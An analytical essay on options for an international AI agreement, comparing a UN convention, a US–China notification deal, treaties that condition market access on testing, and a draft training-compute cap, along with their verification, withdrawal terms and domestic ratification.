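### A UN framework convention

The ozone treaties are the most encouraging precedent for the UN framework convention that Singapore has suggested exploring. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed states to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding restrictions two years later. Finke finds that no state has withdrawn from either.

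The Montreal Protocol gave states strong reasons to join. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and richer countries later agreed to pay into a fund for poorer ones. The US Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, and China joined in 1991, after governments agreed on the fund. An AI convention could create similar incentives by offering members testing expertise and restricting some trade with non-members.

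Frontier AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, though. Finke therefore suggests that an AI agreement should have restrictions from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later. This would protect against a dangerous model in the first few years but make the agreement harder to join.

The convention would contradict the American position on UN governance. Other states could go ahead without the United States, but a protocol on testing would then bind few of the companies that train frontier models. The London think tank Chatham House also warns that the UN's practice of deciding by consensus tends to weaken agreements.

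A convention without the United States could still help countries that use AI but don't develop it. It could train incident response teams, which most low-income countries lack, and give governments a standard way to ask a foreign developer about an attack. Members would probably stay for those benefits and for a vote on the protocols.

### An agreement between the United States and China

A bilateral agreement would avoid the global body that the Trump administration rejects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes how such a bilateral agreement might grow. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

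In the early stages of this path, the US and Chinese governments would set up secure channels, notify each other before large training runs, and make yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. The disclosures would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and data centre locations, but not model weights or algorithms. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi announced in September is a first piece of these arrangements.

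A binding 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. It didn't limit how many missiles either side could have. A similar agreement on AI could require notice before any training run above, say, 10²⁷ operations.

Each side could partly check the other's notices. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with the computing capacity of more than 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Intelligence agencies can probably find sites a tenth as large. A satellite can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one, so a government that suspected cheating would need other evidence.

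Trump has said he keeps his distance from China on AI because of the United States' lead. Notices would reduce that lead only a little, while limits would reduce it much more. China might ask for looser chip controls in return, and it would have to explain why it was making rules with one other country after criticising "exclusive small circles".

Other states could later join by giving the same notices. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly everyone else, through their influence, access to computing and, if necessary, sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that a few states would still stay out. It has about 190 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

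### Middle powers and market access

A treaty based on Macron's idea of conditional market access could require a frontier model to pass common tests before developers sell it in member countries. The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on anyone who offers a model in the EU, so the change would be that several large markets impose the same duties.

Whether a developer would comply depends heavily on how many markets require the tests. Suppose passing them costs a developer $200 million a year, and it makes a profit of $50 million a year in each of ten countries. The developer would leave if only one country demanded the tests, but if all ten did, it would pay the $200 million to keep $500 million. The treaty would still work with five members, where the developer makes $250 million, but not with three, where it makes $150 million.

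The same arithmetic shows why members might stay and how the treaty could fail. While membership is well above the minimum, one government could leave to attract a developer without changing much for the others. If several left, developers would stop complying and the remaining members would lose access to the models.

The evaluation framework promised in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) could supply the tests. Google and Meta have not signed the call (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026), but a condition on market access would apply to them anyway.

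Macron has also proposed something close to a condition of market access for AI models that children use. According to Tuổi Trẻ's *Pháp muốn AI phải được 'kiểm định'*, he said AI companies would accept independent testing and certification before their models reach children. France would promote such rules in Europe and urge the United States and Canada to follow. He described this as a foundation for rules on the most advanced systems. Child safety is probably an easier place to start, because governments that disagree about superintelligence can still agree on it.

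Market access, however, gives both sides leverage. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that after Washington cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June, Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment. Leaders at the summit also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. A government that hopes to become a trusted partner has a reason not to block American products.

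Chatham House thinks this anxiety about access has made middle powers less interested in strict rules. The autumn's calls for oversight are evidence against this, but signing a call is much easier than keeping a popular model off the market.

Middle powers could reduce their dependence by building their own models. Macron said in June that France would spend more on its own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) reports that two of its staff signed a call for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. A shared model would give members a strong reason to stay in the treaty, but it would also make them developers, who might then want looser rules.

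Verification would be relatively simple for models on sale, because a developer that refused evaluators access couldn't sell in member countries. The treaty would not cover models that companies use only internally. It would also be hard to apply to models whose weights anyone can download, since people in member countries could get them without the developer selling anything.

### A cap on training compute

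The full agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted goes much further than any government's stated position. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would have no oversight. Developers could train existing models further using at most 10²³ operations.

To enforce this, the draft covers chips as well as training. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could train a small model but would find it hard to break the ban.

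Members would also have to ban research that makes AI more capable or easier to train. Without such a ban, a cap would weaken quickly unless members kept lowering it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could after five years produce what takes 243 (3⁵) times as many today, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶, which is well above California's threshold.

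The draft depends on the United States and China at almost every point. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run in writing, wherever it took place. The council could amend the treaty for everyone. Other members could attend review conferences and suggest changes, but they could not block an amendment.

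This arrangement gives the two powers a strong reason to stay, but many other states would find it hard to accept. China and most of the autumn's signatories want broad participation in AI governance, and many developing countries dislike treaties that divide the world into haves and have-nots. The council could admit more members, but each new member would also get a veto.

The council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues base the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the possible veto by having both powers run their own intelligence operations to check compliance.

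If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the draft would let members impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. It applies this to non-members too and justifies it as self-defence. That is legally doubtful, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is hard to describe as one.

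The United States opposes international limits, and Europe is moving towards more computing. Macron said in early December that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that the United States would lose its lead under it. They present it as a text governments can have ready if leaders come to fear superintelligence as much as Scher and colleagues do.

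### How would a cap end?

A government may be more willing to accept a cap if it knows when the cap would end. Finke looked at eight precedents: the START treaty on nuclear arms, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear ban treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the ozone agreements. None sets a test for when it has achieved its purpose and can end. Their provisions for ending obligations mostly cover states that want to leave early.

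States gave notice to leave four of the eight agreements. Japan ended the naval treaty, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and, twice, the Paris Agreement. Notice periods across the eight ranged from three months for the biological weapons treaty to two years for the naval treaty.

A cap on AI needs what Finke calls relaxation conditions, under which members may raise the limit. The most meaningful conditions are hard to check. Progress in safety research would be a good sign that larger models are safe, but experts may disagree about whether there has been enough. A fixed date is easy to check but is not evidence of safety. A period without AI incidents falls somewhere between these two, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

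Finke therefore recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. This makes joining less risky for a reluctant government. But if an extension needs everyone's consent, a member that wants the cap to end only has to reject every proposal. Developers who expected that could spend the five years preparing for the limits to end.

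Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on how long a state outside the treaty that was far behind would need to build a data centre once it had acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond when the outsider was ready to train.

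The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, so the same member would still be bound eight months after the outsider could start. Their draft would also make a departing state give up its large chip clusters, and would leave that state open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. The two proposals differ because Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to stop outsiders, while Finke assumes that it may not be able to. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

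A short notice period also helps a member that wants to race ahead, since its rivals would have only four months to react. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites had longer notice periods.

### Is an enforceable agreement politically impossible?

Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are currently politically untenable for both the United States and China. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept international constraints. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Companies also have commercial reasons to resist, and most governments lack the staff and computing power to check what companies tell them.

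The argument about the United States is too strong. American law can restrain American developers, but it can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model that helps someone attack American hospitals. An agreement could give Washington some influence over such releases. The government has so far preferred to rely on chip controls and the country's lead in AI, but that preference reflects a judgement about its interests and could change.

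Incidents could change states' positions. Chatham House thinks lasting governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. This year's evidence is mixed. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel within months of the summer's problems with AI agents. But when the US government became worried about Anthropic's models in June, it first cut off foreigners' access, which Macron called a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to KSAT. A crisis will make a treaty more attractive only if governments believe cooperation would have helped prevent the crisis.

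The Chinese objection depends on what inspectors need to see. They can count chips and measure power use without touching a model's weights. They can also test a model by sending it questions while the weights stay on the developer's computers, but they would need a way to confirm that the developer actually uses that model. In future, secure chips might report what kind of work they are doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a version able to resist a capable state would take two to five years.

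These methods support modest duties, such as registering data centres or announcing training runs, better than they support a strict cap. Under the draft cap, developers would have to show inspectors their training code and data, and give the technical body copies of a monitored model on request. Other governments would need the owner's permission to get the model. This level of access is very close to what Chatham House says China would refuse. The models would be small by today's standards, though, because larger training runs would be illegal.

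Rival states have accepted intrusive verification before. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The two countries sometimes left out restrictions they could not verify. Their 1963 test ban, for example, did not cover underground nuclear tests, because these were hard to detect.

Those treaties dealt with weapons that governments owned, whereas companies own most frontier models and earn money from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, since its inspectors visit private chemical plants in both the United States and China. But neither country depends on those plants for a military lead, and both may come to believe that they depend on frontier AI for one.

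### Ratification at home

The US Senate can approve a treaty only with a two-thirds vote. Neither party has held that share of seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in 1997, but two years later a treaty banning all nuclear tests failed to win even a majority.

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule in two ways. Congress can approve an agreement by a simple majority in each house, as it does with most trade deals. A president can also conclude some agreements alone, using powers from the Constitution or earlier laws. All of these agreements are binding under international law. The 1988 agreement on missile launches took effect without a Senate vote, and an agreement to exchange notices about AI training probably could too.

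An agreement that forced companies to test their models or stay below a cap would be harder to conclude without a Senate vote, because the president would usually need Congress to pass a law imposing new duties on them. It would also be less likely to last. Barack Obama accepted the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump twice withdrew from it. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask whether the next president would keep an agreement made by the current one.

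In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, negotiates treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones, including any that conflict with existing Chinese law, while the State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself. The committee is very unlikely to defy the Communist Party's leaders, so ratification depends mainly on persuading them. Even if they agree to sign a treaty, ratification is not guaranteed. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has never ratified it.

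In the EU, the Council, which represents national governments, authorises the Commission to negotiate an agreement. The Council later decides whether to sign and conclude it, usually after the European Parliament has consented. Most subjects require only a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Foreign and security policy generally requires unanimity.

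The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on its own, and could probably do the same with a treaty on testing commercial models, because its AI Act already covers them. But national security remains the responsibility of member states, so if a treaty let inspectors into military computing sites, all 27 might have to ratify it separately, which can take years. The EU's trade agreement with Canada has applied provisionally since 2017, and several national parliaments had still not approved it eight years later.

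A treaty that cannot take effect until particular states ratify it may never bind anyone. The nuclear test ban treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states, including the United States and China, have ratified it, and after 30 years it is still not in force.

### What should a forecast ask?

Some of the most pessimistic judgements about an AI treaty cannot be scored for accuracy. Chatham House, for example, calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" but gives no probability or date.

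Forecasters would need to word their questions carefully. The answer to "Will an international treaty on AI enter into force by the end of 2027?" would be yes if four more suitable signatories ratified the Council of Europe's convention in time, even though it contains no duty specific to frontier AI. Readers could mistake that yes for an agreement to control dangerous models. "Will the United States and China both be bound by a limit on training compute by the end of 2030?" sets a much stricter condition, and a forecaster could reasonably give the two questions very different probabilities.

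The word "ratify" can also mislead. If the question required a US Senate vote, it would exclude a binding agreement to exchange notices of training runs, which may be the kind of agreement the two governments could reach soonest.
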